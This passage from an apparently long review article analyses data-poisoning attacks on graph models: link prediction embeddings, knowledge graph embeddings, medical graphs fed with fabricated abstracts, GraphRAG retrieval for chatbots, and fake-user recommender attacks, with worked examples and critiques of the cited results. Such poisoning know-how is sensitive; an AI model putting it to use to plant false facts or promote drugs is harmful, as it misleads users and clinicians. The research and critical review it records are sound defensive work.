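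| Cora, delete | DeepWalk | 0.917 | 0.913 | 0.916 | 0.835 |
| Cora, delete | LINE | 0.909 | 0.886 | 0.888 | 0.861 |
| Citeseer, add | DeepWalk | 0.940 | 0.942 | 0.828 | 0.433 |
| Citeseer, add | LINE | 0.938 | 0.936 | 0.924 | 0.570 |
| Citeseer, delete | DeepWalk | 0.940 | 0.918 | 0.922 | 0.832 |
| Citeseer, delete | LINE | 0.938 | 0.893 | 0.888 | 0.880 |

Random additions had almost no effect, while the same number of optimised additions sharply lowered DeepWalk's average precision. On a balanced test, random guessing gives an average precision of about 0.5, so the poisoned DeepWalk was no better than guessing on Cora. On Citeseer it was worse, tending to rank unlinked pairs above real links. Even 25 added links lowered its average precision on Cora to 0.832. Deletions did less harm, and for LINE on Citeseer, optimised deletions did only slightly more harm than random ones.

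The link counts in Sun and colleagues' paper make these budgets look too large for Cora and too small for Citeseer. The paper lists Cora with 2,708 nodes and 2,708 links, apparently a copying error. Li and colleagues give 5,429 links, which makes 300 additions 5.5% of the links, not 11%. For Citeseer, Sun and colleagues give 7,336 links. Bojchevski and Günnemann use a Citeseer graph with the same counts but describe 250 changes as 6.8% of its links, which is correct only if the 7,336 includes every link twice, once in each direction. In that case, 300 additions are 8.2% of the links, not 4.1%.

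The attacker in these experiments also knows the held-out links, which are real links missing from the training graph. The attacker needs them to compute $L$, and Sun and colleagues optimise on the same test pairs that they use to measure the damage. Few real attackers would know these links. Sun and colleagues also set aside a validation set, and optimising on that instead would have shown how much of the damage extends to pairs the attacker didn't know about.

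### Links between communities

In Sun and colleagues' co-author network of machine learning and security researchers, 39 of the 40 links that the optimiser ranked highest for addition joined people from different fields, compared with only 3.6% of the existing links. Sun and colleagues suggest that such links disrupt the flow of information between the two communities. In DeepWalk, random walks would cross between the fields more often, and training would bring together the embeddings of people who have little in common. Many unlinked test pairs also cross between communities, so their scores would rise towards those of real links.

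However, the right comparison is with random additions, not with the 3.6% figure. The two fields are the same size, so about 53% of the unlinked pairs cross between them, and 40 random additions would have included about 21 cross-field links. Random additions did no harm on Cora, even though most of them probably cross between its seven categories of papers, so joining different communities can't be the whole explanation.

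The links may also need to reinforce each other, because DeepWalk's embeddings keep only the strongest patterns in the matrix they approximate. For example, linking each of five nodes in one community to each of five nodes in another adds 25 links, which form a block with a singular value of 5. If the 25 links join separate pairs of nodes instead, the largest singular value is only 1. A low-dimensional embedding is therefore more likely to reproduce the block than the scattered links. This example is simplified, since DeepWalk's actual matrix also involves degrees and a logarithm. Sun and colleagues don't report how concentrated their 39 links were.

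The graphs that Li and colleagues poisoned offer some support. In their Cora example, an attack with a 20% budget shortened the average path from 6.8 steps to 5.0, which random additions might also have done. But it raised the clustering coefficient, which measures how often a node's neighbours are linked to each other, from 0.24 to 0.30. Scattered links in a sparse graph form few triangles and would normally lower this number, so the added links were probably bunched together. But Li and colleagues don't say whether the attack was targeted, and some bunching around the chosen pair would be unsurprising in a targeted attack.

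DeepWalk's longer reach probably explains why its accuracy fell more than LINE's. Suppose every node has four links and the graph contains no short loops. A new link between two distant nodes creates routes of three steps or fewer between 49 pairs of nodes, including the two it joins. DeepWalk learns from all these routes, while LINE's training data gains only the new link.

### When removing links does more harm

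Bojchevski and Günnemann also attacked link prediction based on DeepWalk, but found that removing links had a stronger effect than adding them. Their target set contained a random 10% of the links in a larger version of Cora and three times as many unlinked pairs. Changing roughly 1,000 links (about 12.5%) reduced average precision by almost 10%. Sun and colleagues lowered performance far more with fewer than a third as many changes.

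The two experiments differ in too many ways to identify one cause, but the search method is a likely one. Scoring each change separately, as Bojchevski and Günnemann do, works well for deletions but would miss a group of added links that have little effect individually but more together. Sun and colleagues adjust all the weights together over many steps, so one link's weight can rise in response to another's. If Bojchevski and Günnemann considered only 20,000 random candidates for addition, as they did in their general attack on the embeddings, they covered about 0.5% of the possible pairs and probably missed most of the best ones.

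They looked for a simpler way to identify harmful links and didn't find one. The 1,000 links that their general attack ranked highest on Cora joined nodes of low, medium and high degree, and were no more or less central than other links. This fits the weak results of the high-degree baseline on the same kind of graph.

For the VGAE, Li and colleagues report that AUC and average precision both fell substantially as the budget rose from 1% to 5% of the links. A larger budget had helped their targeted attack little, but lowering accuracy on a whole test set takes more changes than altering the prediction for a single pair. Their method's lead over six earlier attacks also shrank, and they describe it as "slightly surpassing" them. They plot these results without giving the values, so the size of the lead is hard to judge. The lead may be small because their method uses a single gradient, which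 can't account for how the changes interact.

An attacker who can't see the test pairs can still do damage, but may need a much larger budget. *LoReTTA* (Pal, Bachina and colleagues, 2025) attacks graph neural networks that learn from a stream of dated interactions. The attacker sees only the training data and knows nothing about the model. The attack removes the links that seem most important, using measures such as a version of PageRank that respects the order of events. It then replaces them with links between nodes that have never interacted but were active at around the same time, while keeping each node's number of links about the same. With a budget of 30% of the links, mean reciprocal rank fell by an average of 29.5% across four models and four datasets. On one dataset, a record of Wikipedia edits, just removing links did as much harm as the full attack, or slightly more.

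### Breaking the rules of a knowledge graph

In a knowledge graph, an untargeted attacker can disrupt regularities that support many predictions. In *Untargeted Adversarial Attack on Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2024) first extract rules from the training triples, such as "if X was born in Z, and Z is located in Y, then X was born in Y". Their deletion attack removes triples that follow from the most reliable rules. Their addition attack takes the least reliable rules, replaces one relation in each, and inserts the resulting false conclusions. The attacker sees neither the test triples nor the victim model.

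They tested seven models at a budget of 10% of the training triples. On FB15k-237, a graph of general facts, the deletion attack reduced Hits@10 by 7% to 8% for the five models that don't learn explicit rules, while random deletion reduced it by 5% to 7%. On the sparser WN18RR, the attack reduced it by 15% to 18% for the same models, against 8% to 10% for random deletion. RNNLogic had the largest loss on either graph, 31%. It predicts from learned rules, so it depends directly on what the attack removes.

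Additions were less reliable. On both graphs, the chosen additions hurt TransE more than random ones did, but the two graph neural networks lost more accuracy from random additions. The weak effect of random changes agrees with *Performance Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Embedding Approaches under Non-adversarial Attacks* (Kapoor, Sharma and colleagues, 2024), which found that perturbing the graph did less harm than perturbing the model's parameters, and much less than perturbing the training labels, across five models and five graphs.

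### Choosing triples by their scores

Memariani and colleagues do without rules and use only the plausibility score that a model gives each training triple. In *When Confidence Turns Against You*, the attack has four steps:

1. Train a surrogate model on the clean graph and score every training triple.
2. Sort the triples by score and divide them into ten equal bands.
3. Pick one band and draw triples from it at random, up to a budget of 2%, 4% or 6% of the training set.
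4. In each of these triples, replace the head, relation or tail with a random alternative, then train the victim model on the result.

The random baseline, adapted from *Robustness Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Embedding Models Under Non-targeted Attacks* (Kapoor, Sharma and colleagues, 2025), corrupts triples as the attack does but draws them from the whole training set. The experiments cover eight models, with six seeds per setting. The table gives the drop in mean reciprocal rank at the 6% budget, averaged over the models. The attack's figure uses the most damaging band for each model.

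| Graph | Contents | Triples per entity | Random | Worst band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KINSHIP | Family ties | 205.5 | 9.1% | 13.4% |
| UMLS | Medical terms | 96.7 | 13.5% | 15.5% |
| FB15k-237 | General facts | 42.7 | 6.3% | 9.2% |
| NELL-995-h100 | Facts extracted from text | 5.2 | 6.9% | 12.2% |
| WN18RR | Word meanings | 4.5 | 13.7% | 19.4% |

The averages combine very different results for individual models. On KINSHIP, the accuracy of TransH, a relative of TransE, fell by 20.6% with the worst band but only 5.9% with random corruption. For Keci on the same graph, the figures were 13.3% and 11.7%.

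The density of a graph affects which triples do the most damage when corrupted. In the three denser graphs, the most damaging band to corrupt was usually in the upper half of the scores, but often just below the top. Memariani and colleagues explain that the model relies on these triples, while the highest-scoring ones tend to be so well supported by other triples that corrupting them changes little. In the two sparse graphs, the most damaging band was more often in the lower half. A low-scoring triple in a sparse graph may be one of only a few facts about an entity, so replacing it removes much of what the model could learn.

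Density predicts the total damage less well. Accuracy fell most on WN18RR, the sparsest graph, but it also fell more on UMLS than on NELL-995-h100, even though UMLS has nearly 20 times as many triples per entity. A budget of 6 per cent is 313 triples in UMLS but more than 16,000 in FB15k-237, where so many changes would be conspicuous.

### One random baseline against ten attempts

The comparison with random corruption favours the attack, because the attack's figure is the largest of ten averages and the baseline's is a single average. If the score bands made no difference, the baseline would have the largest drop in only one of every 11 combinations of graph, model and budget. The attack would therefore come out ahead in about 109 of the 120 combinations by selection alone. It came out ahead in 115, which is not much better.

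Many of the attack's smaller leads over the baseline could be entirely due to picking the best of ten. The largest of ten random draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The median gap between attack and baseline is 2.7 percentage points, so noise with a standard deviation of about 1.8 points in each averaged drop could produce a gap that size even if the bands didn't really differ. Noise can't plausibly explain the 14.7-point gap for TransH on KINSHIP, where the attack's lead also grew steadily with the budget.

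For RotatE on UMLS, random corruption did more harm than the worst band (10.1% against 6.3% at a 6% budget, and 6.1% against 5.0% at 4%), which gives some idea of the noise. The ten bands together contain every training triple, so a random draw should do about as much damage as the average band. Unless corrupting triples from several bands together has some special effect, chance inflated the 10.1% by at least 3.8 points. Some results on the sparse graphs are also erratic. DistMult on NELL-995-h100 lost 5.3% from random corruption at a 4% budget but only 2.9% at 6%.

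Memariani and colleagues compare each band with the baseline using a paired t-test, matching runs by seed, and count a difference as significant if $p<0.05$. They run 1,200 of these tests and mention no correction for multiple testing. Even with no real effect, about 30 bands would appear significantly worse than the baseline. Matching runs by seed also may not remove much of the noise. In *Link Prediction or Perdition*, Méroué, Gandon and Monnin (2026) varied the sources of randomness in training one at a time, including the starting weights, the order of the triples and the choice of false examples. Varying any one source made the predictions about as unstable as varying all of them together. Poisoning the training set can change the order of the triples and the false examples even when the seed stays the same.

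The best evidence that the attack works is that the significant results in dense graphs cluster in the upper bands across different models and budgets, which wouldn't happen by chance. A fairer test would choose one band in advance, such as the eighth for dense graphs, and compare only that band with the baseline. Choosing the band on three of the seeds and measuring the damage on the other three would also work.

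Memariani and colleagues describe an attacker who gets scores for the training triples by querying a deployed model, but in their experiments the scores come from a surrogate trained on the complete clean graph. A real attacker would have to submit every training triple (272,115 for FB15k-237) to a service that returns numerical scores and doesn't limit the number of queries. The experiments show how useful such scores might be, but they don't test whether an attacker could obtain them.

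*Mind The Margins*, a second paper from the same group (Memariani, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), points out that scores for different relations may not be comparable either. Choosing triples from a band of raw scores could therefore partly select for certain relations, especially in WN18RR, which has only 11. The paper instead uses a margin for each triple $(h,r,t)$, which is its score minus the 99th percentile of the scores of alternative tails for the same head and relation. A positive margin means that the model scores the recorded tail higher than nearly all of the alternatives.

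The second paper also tests deletions and additions separately, whereas the corruption attack combines them by replacing a true triple with a false one. Deletions did much more harm. With a 10% budget on UMLS, the most damaging deletions lowered the six models' accuracy by 18.6% to 24.7%, and the most damaging additions lowered it by 2.5% to 7.3%. Much of the damage in the corruption experiments may therefore come from losing the true triples. The most damaging deletions usually removed triples with middling margins, while the most damaging additions used tails that the model scored as implausible.

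*Mind The Margins* again reports only the strongest variant for each setting, this time out of six, including random deletion. Its largest drop, 60.9% for Keci on FB15k-237, is identical whether the deletions were chosen using a single model or a group of models. Random deletion is the only variant the two designs share, so it probably caused the drop.

Adding triples sometimes improved the models, by as much as 24.7% for ComplEx on WN18RR. The largest gains came most often from triples that a model already ranked near the top. Knowledge graphs are incomplete, so some of these triples were probably true.

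## False facts in knowledge graphs

A targeted attacker of a knowledge graph wants the trained model to accept a chosen false triple or reject a chosen true one. A stored false fact is a false triple in the graph itself, where anyone who looks it up will find it. An inferred false fact is a false triple that the graph doesn't contain but the model ranks highly because of other triples. An editor can remove a stored false fact by deleting one line, but an inferred one persists until somebody finds the triples that caused it and retrains the model without them.

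### How other triples move an entity

In TransE, the head embedding plus the relation embedding should be close to the tail embedding. Suppose each embedding has two numbers, "works for" is $(3,0)$, and "lives in" and "votes in" are both $(0,1)$. The firms Acme and Bolt are at $(4,0)$ and $(4,4)$, and the towns Easton and Weston are at $(1,1)$ and $(1,5)$.

The graph records that Dana lives in Weston and votes in Weston. Both triples fit perfectly if Dana is at the tail minus the relation, which is $(1,5)-(0,1)=(1,4)$. The graph doesn't include Dana's employer, but Dana plus "works for" is $(4,4)$, which is Bolt's position. The model therefore predicts that Dana works for Bolt, and we assume that this is correct.

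The attacker wants the model to predict (Dana, works for, Acme) without inserting that triple. If training minimises squared distances and only Dana's embedding can move, it ends up at the average of the points that Dana's triples imply. The table shows the effect of three changes, made one after another.

| Change | Dana | Distance to Acme | Distance to Bolt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 4) | 4 | 0 |
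| Add (Dana, lives in, Easton) | (1, 2.67) | 2.67 | 1.33 |
| Add (Dana, votes in, Easton) | (1, 2) | 2 | 2 |
| Delete (Dana, lives in, Weston) | (1, 1.33) | 1.33 | 2.67 |

After the third change, the model ranks the false triple first. The deletion would have had no effect on its own, because Dana's other Weston triple also implies $(1,4)$. An entity with many triples is much harder to move. If Dana had 40 true triples that all implied $(1,4)$, adding the first Easton triple would have moved Dana by only about 0.1.

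Real training also moves the embeddings of the other entities and teaches the model to score randomly generated false triples as less plausible. Many implementations use plain distances instead of squared ones, which limits how much a single distant triple can shift the embeddings.

### Direct and indirect changes

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attack against Knowledge Graph Embedding*, automate the choice of triples. They use the gradient of the target triple's score to find the direction in which to move one of its entities. For each triple that they could add, they then compare its score before and after a small step $\epsilon$ in that direction:

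$$\text{benefit}=\lambda_2 f(e+\epsilon,r,t)-\lambda_3 f(e,r,t)$$

Here $e$ is the entity's embedding, $f$ is the model's score (in TransE, minus the distance), and the two $\lambda$s are weights. With both weights at 1 and a step from $(1,4)$ to $(1,3)$, adding (Dana, lives in, Easton) has a benefit of $-3-(-4)=1$. A triple that implied a position of $(5,4)$ for Dana would have a benefit of about $-0.12$, because the step takes her slightly further from that point. For deletions, the subtraction is reversed, so triples that hold the entity where it is have higher benefits.

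The method shifts the embeddings of entities, not relations. Freebase, a large public knowledge graph, has over 30 million entities but only 1,345 relations, so each relation's embedding depends on too many triples for a few changes to shift it.

In an indirect attack, the attacker changes triples about a neighbour of the target entity, which shifts the neighbour's embedding and, in turn, the target's. The effect fades quickly. If Dana has four triples and one of the neighbours in them moves, Dana moves about a quarter as far. Indirect attacks appeal to attackers because somebody who checks only the facts about Dana will find nothing wrong, an argument that *Resilience in Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (2024) repeats.

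Zhang and colleagues tested both kinds of attack on 100 facts from each of two graphs, WN18 and FB15k, which are earlier versions of WN18RR and FB15k-237. All of their experiments lower the scores of true facts, although reversing the direction of the step would raise the score of a false one. The table gives the mean reciprocal rank of the target facts in TransE, which was 0.39 on clean WN18 and 0.26 on clean FB15k.

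| Attack | WN18: changes per fact | Random | Chosen | FB15k: changes per fact | Random | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct deletion | 1 | 0.36 | 0.11 | 4 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| Direct addition | 6 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 8 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Indirect deletion | 5 | 0.44 | 0.35 | 20 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| Indirect addition | 20 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 60 | 0.25 | 0.23 |

Deleting one well-chosen triple per fact did by far the most damage on WN18, where each entity has fewer triples. On FB15k, direct additions were no better than random ones by this measure, but they lowered Hits@10 further (to 0.42, compared with 0.46 for random additions).

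The indirect results are hard to tell from noise. Random indirect deletions raised the score on WN18 from 0.39 to 0.44, a bigger change than the drop to 0.35 from the chosen deletions. The indirect attacks, though stealthier, also needed about three to eight times as many changes as the direct ones. The experiment attacked all 100 facts at once, so the 60 additions per fact add up to 6,000 inserted triples.

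### Looking for the single most influential triple

In *Investigating Robustness and Interpretability of Link Prediction via Adversarial Modifications*, Pezeshkpour, Tian and Singh (2019) allow only one change to the graph per target fact. Their method, CRIAGE, looks for the triple whose insertion or removal would change the target's score most after retraining. One of the models they attack is DistMult, which scores a triple by multiplying the embeddings of its head, relation and tail elementwise and adding up the results.

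The inserted triple must share the target's tail, and CRIAGE assumes that only the tail's embedding moves. Let $z$ be the product of the target's head and relation embeddings, and $z'$ the same product for the inserted triple. The estimated change in the target's score is

$$\Delta=(1-\varphi)\,z^\top\big(H+\varphi(1-\varphi)z'z'^\top\big)^{-1}z'$$

where $H$ contains the second derivatives of the training loss for the tail's embedding, and $\varphi$ is the probability that the clean model gives the inserted triple. The factor $1-\varphi$ means that a triple the model already believes has almost no effect. Roughly speaking, an inserted triple raises the target's score if $z'$ is similar to $z$ and lowers it if $z'$ points the opposite way.

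On YAGO3-10, a graph of general facts, a single target has about 4.5 million possible insertions. CRIAGE avoids testing them all by optimising $z'$ and using a trained network to convert the result into an entity and a relation. On two small graphs, Pezeshkpour and colleagues compared CRIAGE's estimates with the results of retraining for ten random targets. The estimates and the retraining results ranked candidate triples similarly, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.99.

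One version of the attack, CRIAGE-Add, lowers the model's score for the true fact. Another, CRIAGE-FT, raises the score of the false triple ranked just below the true fact. The table shows how often DistMult still ranked the true fact first on YAGO3-10.

| Inserted triple | All 5,000 test facts | 100 facts with the narrowest lead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.0% | 100% |
| Random | 34.9% | 87.6% |
| CRIAGE-Add | 29.1% | 58.0% |
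| CRIAGE-FT | 27.7% | 50.5% |

The paper's introduction reports a largest drop of 50.7%, but that figure covers only the 100 narrow leads and uses a version that picks the better of the two attacks for each fact. Over all test facts, the same version lowered the share by only 10.1 percentage points.

Pezeshkpour and colleagues suggest that raising a false fact is easier because there is no existing evidence to overcome. Of their experiments, CRIAGE-FT comes closest to inducing a chosen false fact, but they report only how far the true fact fell. The false runner-up probably took first place in most of the successful cases, though another false answer could have.

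The inserted triples can be absurd. CRIAGE added a triple giving a Polish district the gender "Amsterdam" to weaken the prediction that the footballer Quincy Promes was born in Amsterdam. Such triples make the tail entity, here Amsterdam, look like a different type of thing, and a simple type check would reject many of them.

Bhardwaj, Kelleher and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Instance Attribution Methods*, compared several ways of finding the most influential training triple. They attacked 100 true facts that the clean model ranked first, deleting or adding one triple for each, and tried only to lower the facts' ranking. Influence functions did no better overall than measures of similarity between triples, which take much less computation.

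For DistMult on WN18RR, deleting the most similar neighbouring triple reduced the mean reciprocal rank from 1.00 to 0.25, while deleting a random neighbouring triple reduced it to 0.87. The most effective additions reduced it only to 0.89. For TransE, no chosen addition did more harm than a random neighbouring one.

Much of the drop to 0.25 may come from deleting the target's reverse, which is in effect a second copy of the answer. Bhardwaj and colleagues represent a DistMult triple by the entry-by-entry product of its three embeddings, which stays the same when the head and tail are swapped. WN18RR includes symmetric relations, such as "similar to", and lists many of their triples in both directions. If the target's reverse is in the training graph, its similarity to the target is exactly 1, so the attack deletes it.

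On FB15k-237, the best deletions reduced DistMult's score from 1.00 to 0.56, but deleting 100 random triples from anywhere in the graph reduced it to 0.68. Those 100 triples are only 0.04% of the training graph, so the drop to 0.68 probably occurred because facts ranked first in one training run don't all rank first in the next. The choice of triples therefore accounts for only about 0.12 of the 0.44 drop.

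### Symmetry, inversion and composition

Pezeshkpour and colleagues also used CRIAGE to find which existing triples mattered most to each prediction in YAGO3-10, and the results formed recognisable rules. For example, if A is married to C and C has a child B, the models tend to infer that B is also A's child. A false marriage in the graph could therefore lead a model to infer a false parent-child link.

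In *Poisoning Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Relation Inference Patterns*, Bhardwaj, Kelleher and colleagues (2021) based attacks on three such regularities. The last column shows which insertions would support the false triple about Dana.

| Pattern | Rule | Condition in TransE | Inserted triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | $(x,r,y)$ implies $(y,r,x)$ | $r\approx0$ | (Acme, works for, Dana) |
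| Inversion | $(x,r',y)$ implies $(y,r,x)$ | $r+r'\approx0$ | (Acme, employs, Dana) |
| Composition | $(x,r_1,z)$ and $(z,r_2,y)$ imply $(x,r,y)$ | $r_1+r_2\approx r$ | (Dana, manages, Plant 7) and (Plant 7, owned by, Acme) |

If the model has learned that "employs" is $(-3,0)$, the opposite of "works for", the triple (Acme, employs, Dana) implies that Dana is at $(4,0)+(-3,0)=(1,0)$, the same point that the Easton triples implied. Combining two relations can also imply this point. If "manages" is $(1,-1)$ and "owned by" is $(2,1)$, they add up to $(3,0)$, which is the vector for "works for". With Plant 7 at $(2,-1)$, the triple (Dana, manages, Plant 7) again implies $(1,0)$ for Dana. The attacker doesn't need to insert (Plant 7, owned by, Acme) if the graph already contains it.

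Symmetry has a different effect, because "works for" isn't symmetric and its embedding is far from zero. The triple (Acme, works for, Dana) implies that Dana is at $(7,0)$, and averaging this with the two Weston triples puts her at $(3,2.67)$. Acme is now 3.33 away from the predicted employer instead of 4, while Bolt is 2.40 away instead of 0. The false triple fits only a little better, but the true one no longer fits perfectly, so a third firm could rank above Bolt.

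DistMult always gives a triple and its reverse the same score. Inserting (Acme, works for, Dana) is therefore equivalent to inserting the false triple (Dana, works for, Acme). The rules of the experiment forbid the attacker from inserting the false triple but allow its reverse.

Bhardwaj and colleagues raise the rank of false facts only to lower the rank of true ones. For each true fact, they choose false decoys that differ from it in the head or the tail, and insert triples that should lift the decoys above it. They target every test fact that the clean model ranked in the top ten, which gives more than 1,000 targets for each model. The table shows the targets' mean reciprocal rank on WN18RR under the most damaging of three ways to choose the decoys.

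| Model | Clean | Random nearby additions | Zhang and colleagues | Symmetry | Inversion | Composition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistMult | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| ComplEx | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| ConvE | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| TransE | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.53 |

The symmetry attack did the most harm to the first three models, and on TransE it tied with the earlier attack. Its lead was much smaller on FB15k-237, where it and the earlier attack both reduced ComplEx's score to 0.51. The inversion attack probably did badly because the makers of both graphs had removed inverse relations. On WN18, which still has them, inversion was the most effective attack on ComplEx, but symmetry did more harm to the other three models.

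The composition attack was meant to lower the ranks of true facts, but on TransE it raised them. Bhardwaj and colleagues suspect that the added pattern helped the model with all triples, since the decoys also ranked higher.

They report the decoys' gains only as average relative increases, in an appendix chart. Even a hundredfold increase can leave a decoy in only 100th place. These four studies therefore provide much stronger evidence that an attacker can suppress a true fact than induce a chosen false one. In all four, the attacker also has access to the trained embeddings. Memariani and colleagues list later attacks that don't need this access, including one in which a program learns from observed changes in the target's score.

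### Graphs built from text

Many knowledge graphs are built by programs that extract triples from documents, so an attacker may be able to add a false fact without editing the graph directly. Xi, Du and colleagues (2023), in *On the Security Risks of Knowledge Graph Reasoning*, point out that security companies have to quickly add new threat reports from open sources. Medical graphs rely more on curated sources, but they include more third-party data as they grow.

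*Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) builds a graph from about 3.8 million medical papers. Its nodes include roughly 38,000 genes, 16,500 drugs and 5,400 diseases. Embedding models rank the drugs by relevance to a disease. The study tests the ranking and the extraction separately before combining them.

To test the ranking, Yang and colleagues added one link between a promoted drug and a disease directly to the graph. The share of promoted drugs in the top ten for their disease rose from 1.9% to 64.3%. The false fact is stored in the graph, so the experiment mostly measures how well the models reproduce a link from their training data. More than a third of the drugs still stayed outside the top ten. The promoted drugs were apparently not a random sample, since 1.9% of them were in the top ten before the link was added, compared with 0.06%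 expected for random drugs.

In the extraction test, four extraction programs processed one fabricated abstract about each of 2,000 unlinked drug–disease pairs. At least 30% of the pairs ended up linked. Many of the false statements never became triples, but one abstract per pair is a very small amount of poisoned text.

In the combined test, a single fabricated abstract among millions of real ones moved 71.3% of drug–disease pairs from the top 1,000 to the top ten. Because a direct link between the drug and the disease is easier to notice, the attack can instead try to create a different missing link that raises the drug's rank indirectly. The false fact is stored in the graph if the link is direct and inferred by the model if it is indirect. The 71.3% figure doesn't separate these cases.

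Another experiment, which aimed to raise a drug's rank across all diseases, gives clearer evidence of inference because a few inserted links can't contain thousands of false facts. Yang and colleagues report that four of the ten drugs that gained most from ten inserted links reached a top-ten ranking with only four. The inserted links repeatedly used the same few diseases, probably because those diseases connect to so much of the graph. Fabricated abstracts worked less well here than links added directly.

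The attack had much less effect when a strict filter removed suspicious links before the ranking. Larger graphs and graphs with more types of node were also more resistant. A graph built from peer-reviewed papers was generally harder to poison than one of the same size built from preprints. Rare and new drugs were easier to promote, as the Dana example suggests, because they have few true links to counter the false ones. Some of the promoted pairs may be real but unrecorded relations.

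Xi and colleagues studied systems that use a knowledge graph to answer questions in several steps, such as how to stop the malware that attacks a certain program. The system has to identify the malware before it can look for a remedy, so a false fact about the first step can change the final answer. The attacker knows only part of the graph and the general type of embedding, and can insert false facts, mislead the person who writes the question, or do both. In a medical case, for over 97% of the targeted questions, the attack led the system to a treatment the attacker had chosen in advance. It did not affect the other questions.

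### Graphs that language models build for retrieval

In retrieval-augmented generation, a chatbot looks up documents before it answers a question. GraphRAG first uses a language model to turn the documents into a knowledge graph, then retrieves entities and relations from it along with passages of text. In *GraphRAG under Fire*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether using a graph makes false documents more or less effective. They used four sets of about 300 questions that each require combining several facts. The table gives the success rates of PoisonedRAG, an existing attack that adds documents containing a wrong answer to each question. LightRAG is another graph-based system.

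| Questions | Ordinary retrieval | GraphRAG | LightRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MuSiQue) | 88.4% | 57.6% | 59.6% |
| Geography | 71.6% | 59.3% | 61.9% |
| Medicine | 69.5% | 58.9% | 56.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 97.4% | 68.4% | 63.2% |

Liang and colleagues give two reasons why the graph helps. When the language model processes true and false statements together, it often leaves the false ones out of the graph. Retrieval is also more likely to select entities with many links, and an invented connection usually leads to an entity with few.

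One false fact in a knowledge graph can affect many answers. Suppose that how to detect a piece of malware and how to stop it both depend on which technique it uses. If the graph stores the wrong technique, the system can infer wrong answers to both questions, even though no document states either answer. An attack that Liang and colleagues designed around such shared relations succeeded on up to 98% of questions. It also needed less false text than PoisonedRAG, but the paper reports the amount inconsistently, as "less than 68%" of PoisonedRAG's text in the abstract and 68% less in the introduction.

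When the attacker's goal is any wrong answer, the study counts every wrong answer as a successful attack, including those the system would have given without one. Questions that combine several facts are hard for language models, so part of a 60% success rate could be ordinary error. Subtracting each system's error rate on clean documents would show how much protection the graph gives.

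## Fake users in recommendation models

Someone attacking a recommender can usually add fake profiles but can't change what real customers bought or watched. The fake profiles therefore affect real users only through the parts of the model that both share, which in matrix factorisation are the item embeddings. They can change a real user's score for a product by moving the product's embedding. They can also move the embeddings of items in the user's history, which shifts the user's own embedding during training.

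### From hand-made profiles to optimised ones

A fake profile contains the item to be promoted and some filler items, which make it resemble a real user's profile. In the 2000s, researchers chose the filler by simple rules and called the result a shilling attack. In a random attack, the filler items are picked at random and get ratings near the site-wide average. In an average attack, each filler item gets a rating near its own average. A popular-item attack, or bandwagon attack, uses well-known items as filler.

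Popular filler helps because many early recommenders looked for users with similar histories and suggested what those users liked. Suppose a shop has 10,000 products and a customer has bought 20 of them. A fake profile with 20 random products has an average of 0.04 products in common with the customer. If the profile lists the 20 bestsellers instead, and the customer had a 10% chance of buying each one, the average rises to two.

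These rules need no model of the recommender. Later attacks optimised the fake profiles against a surrogate model, or trained neural networks to imitate real profiles. *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven attacks, each using fake users equal to 3% of the number of real users. The table shows how many real users had the promoted item in their top ten recommendations.

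| Attack | Instruments, matrix factorisation | Instruments, LightGCN | Yelp, matrix factorisation | Yelp, LightGCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 26.5% | 6.0% | 9.4% | 1.4% |
| Popular-item | 29.7% | 7.2% | 8.6% | 1.2% |
| Gradient attack from 2016 | 39.0% | 8.9% | 10.8% | 2.5% |
| TrialAttack (imitates real profiles) | 48.0% | 13.6% | 14.6% | 5.1% |
| RAGAN (the paper's own) | 63.1% | 25.7% | 24.9% | 13.1% |

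Optimisation helps, although random profiles achieve two thirds of the 2016 attack's hit ratio in the first column. The comparison doesn't include hit ratios for clean models, so some of the users counted may have seen the item without an attack. The datasets are also small. The musical instruments data has 1,429 users and 900 products, with about 11 reviews per product, so the 43 fake users would give the promoted product nearly four times as many reviews as the average product.

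### How co-occurrence moves an item

Two items co-occur when they appear in the same user's history. An attacker can use this to move an item's embedding towards those of people who have never seen the item. In a simple model, each user's embedding is the average of their items' embeddings, and each item's embedding is then updated to the average of its users' embeddings. Suppose a thriller at $(1,0)$ has 1,000 readers, all at $(1,0)$, and a cookbook at $(0,1)$ has four readers, all at $(0,1)$. Nobody has read both, so a thriller reader's score for the cookbook is 0.

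The attacker adds four fake users who have supposedly read both books, which puts each of them at $(0.5,0.5)$. The cookbook's new embedding is the average of four real and four fake readers:

$$\frac{4\,(0,1)+4\,(0.5,0.5)}{8}=(0.25,\,0.75)$$

Every thriller reader's score for the cookbook rises from 0 to 0.25. The thriller's vector stays at about $(0.998,0.002)$ because the thriller has 1,000 real readers. If the cookbook had 400 real readers instead of four, the same fake users would raise the score to only 0.005.

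An obscure item is thus easier to move, but it also has further to go before it displaces the items that people already see. Tang, Wen and Wang measured both effects on the Gowalla data, using 131 fake users, or 1% of the real ones. They promoted sets of five places at a time and counted a hit if any of the five reached a user's top 50. These are their results for matrix factorisation:

| Popularity of the promoted places | Clean | Poisoned | Gain in percentage points |
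|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5% | 10.1% | 14.1% | 3.9 |
| Next 20% | 3.5% | 5.9% | 2.5 |
| Next 25% | 0.7% | 2.9% | 2.2 |
| Bottom half | 0.05% | 1.8% | 1.8 |

The least popular places gained the fewest viewers. Tang, Wen and Wang suggest that this is because the embeddings of these places start further from those of real users. But relative to the number of viewers they started with, these places gained by far the most.

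### Three goals for an attacker

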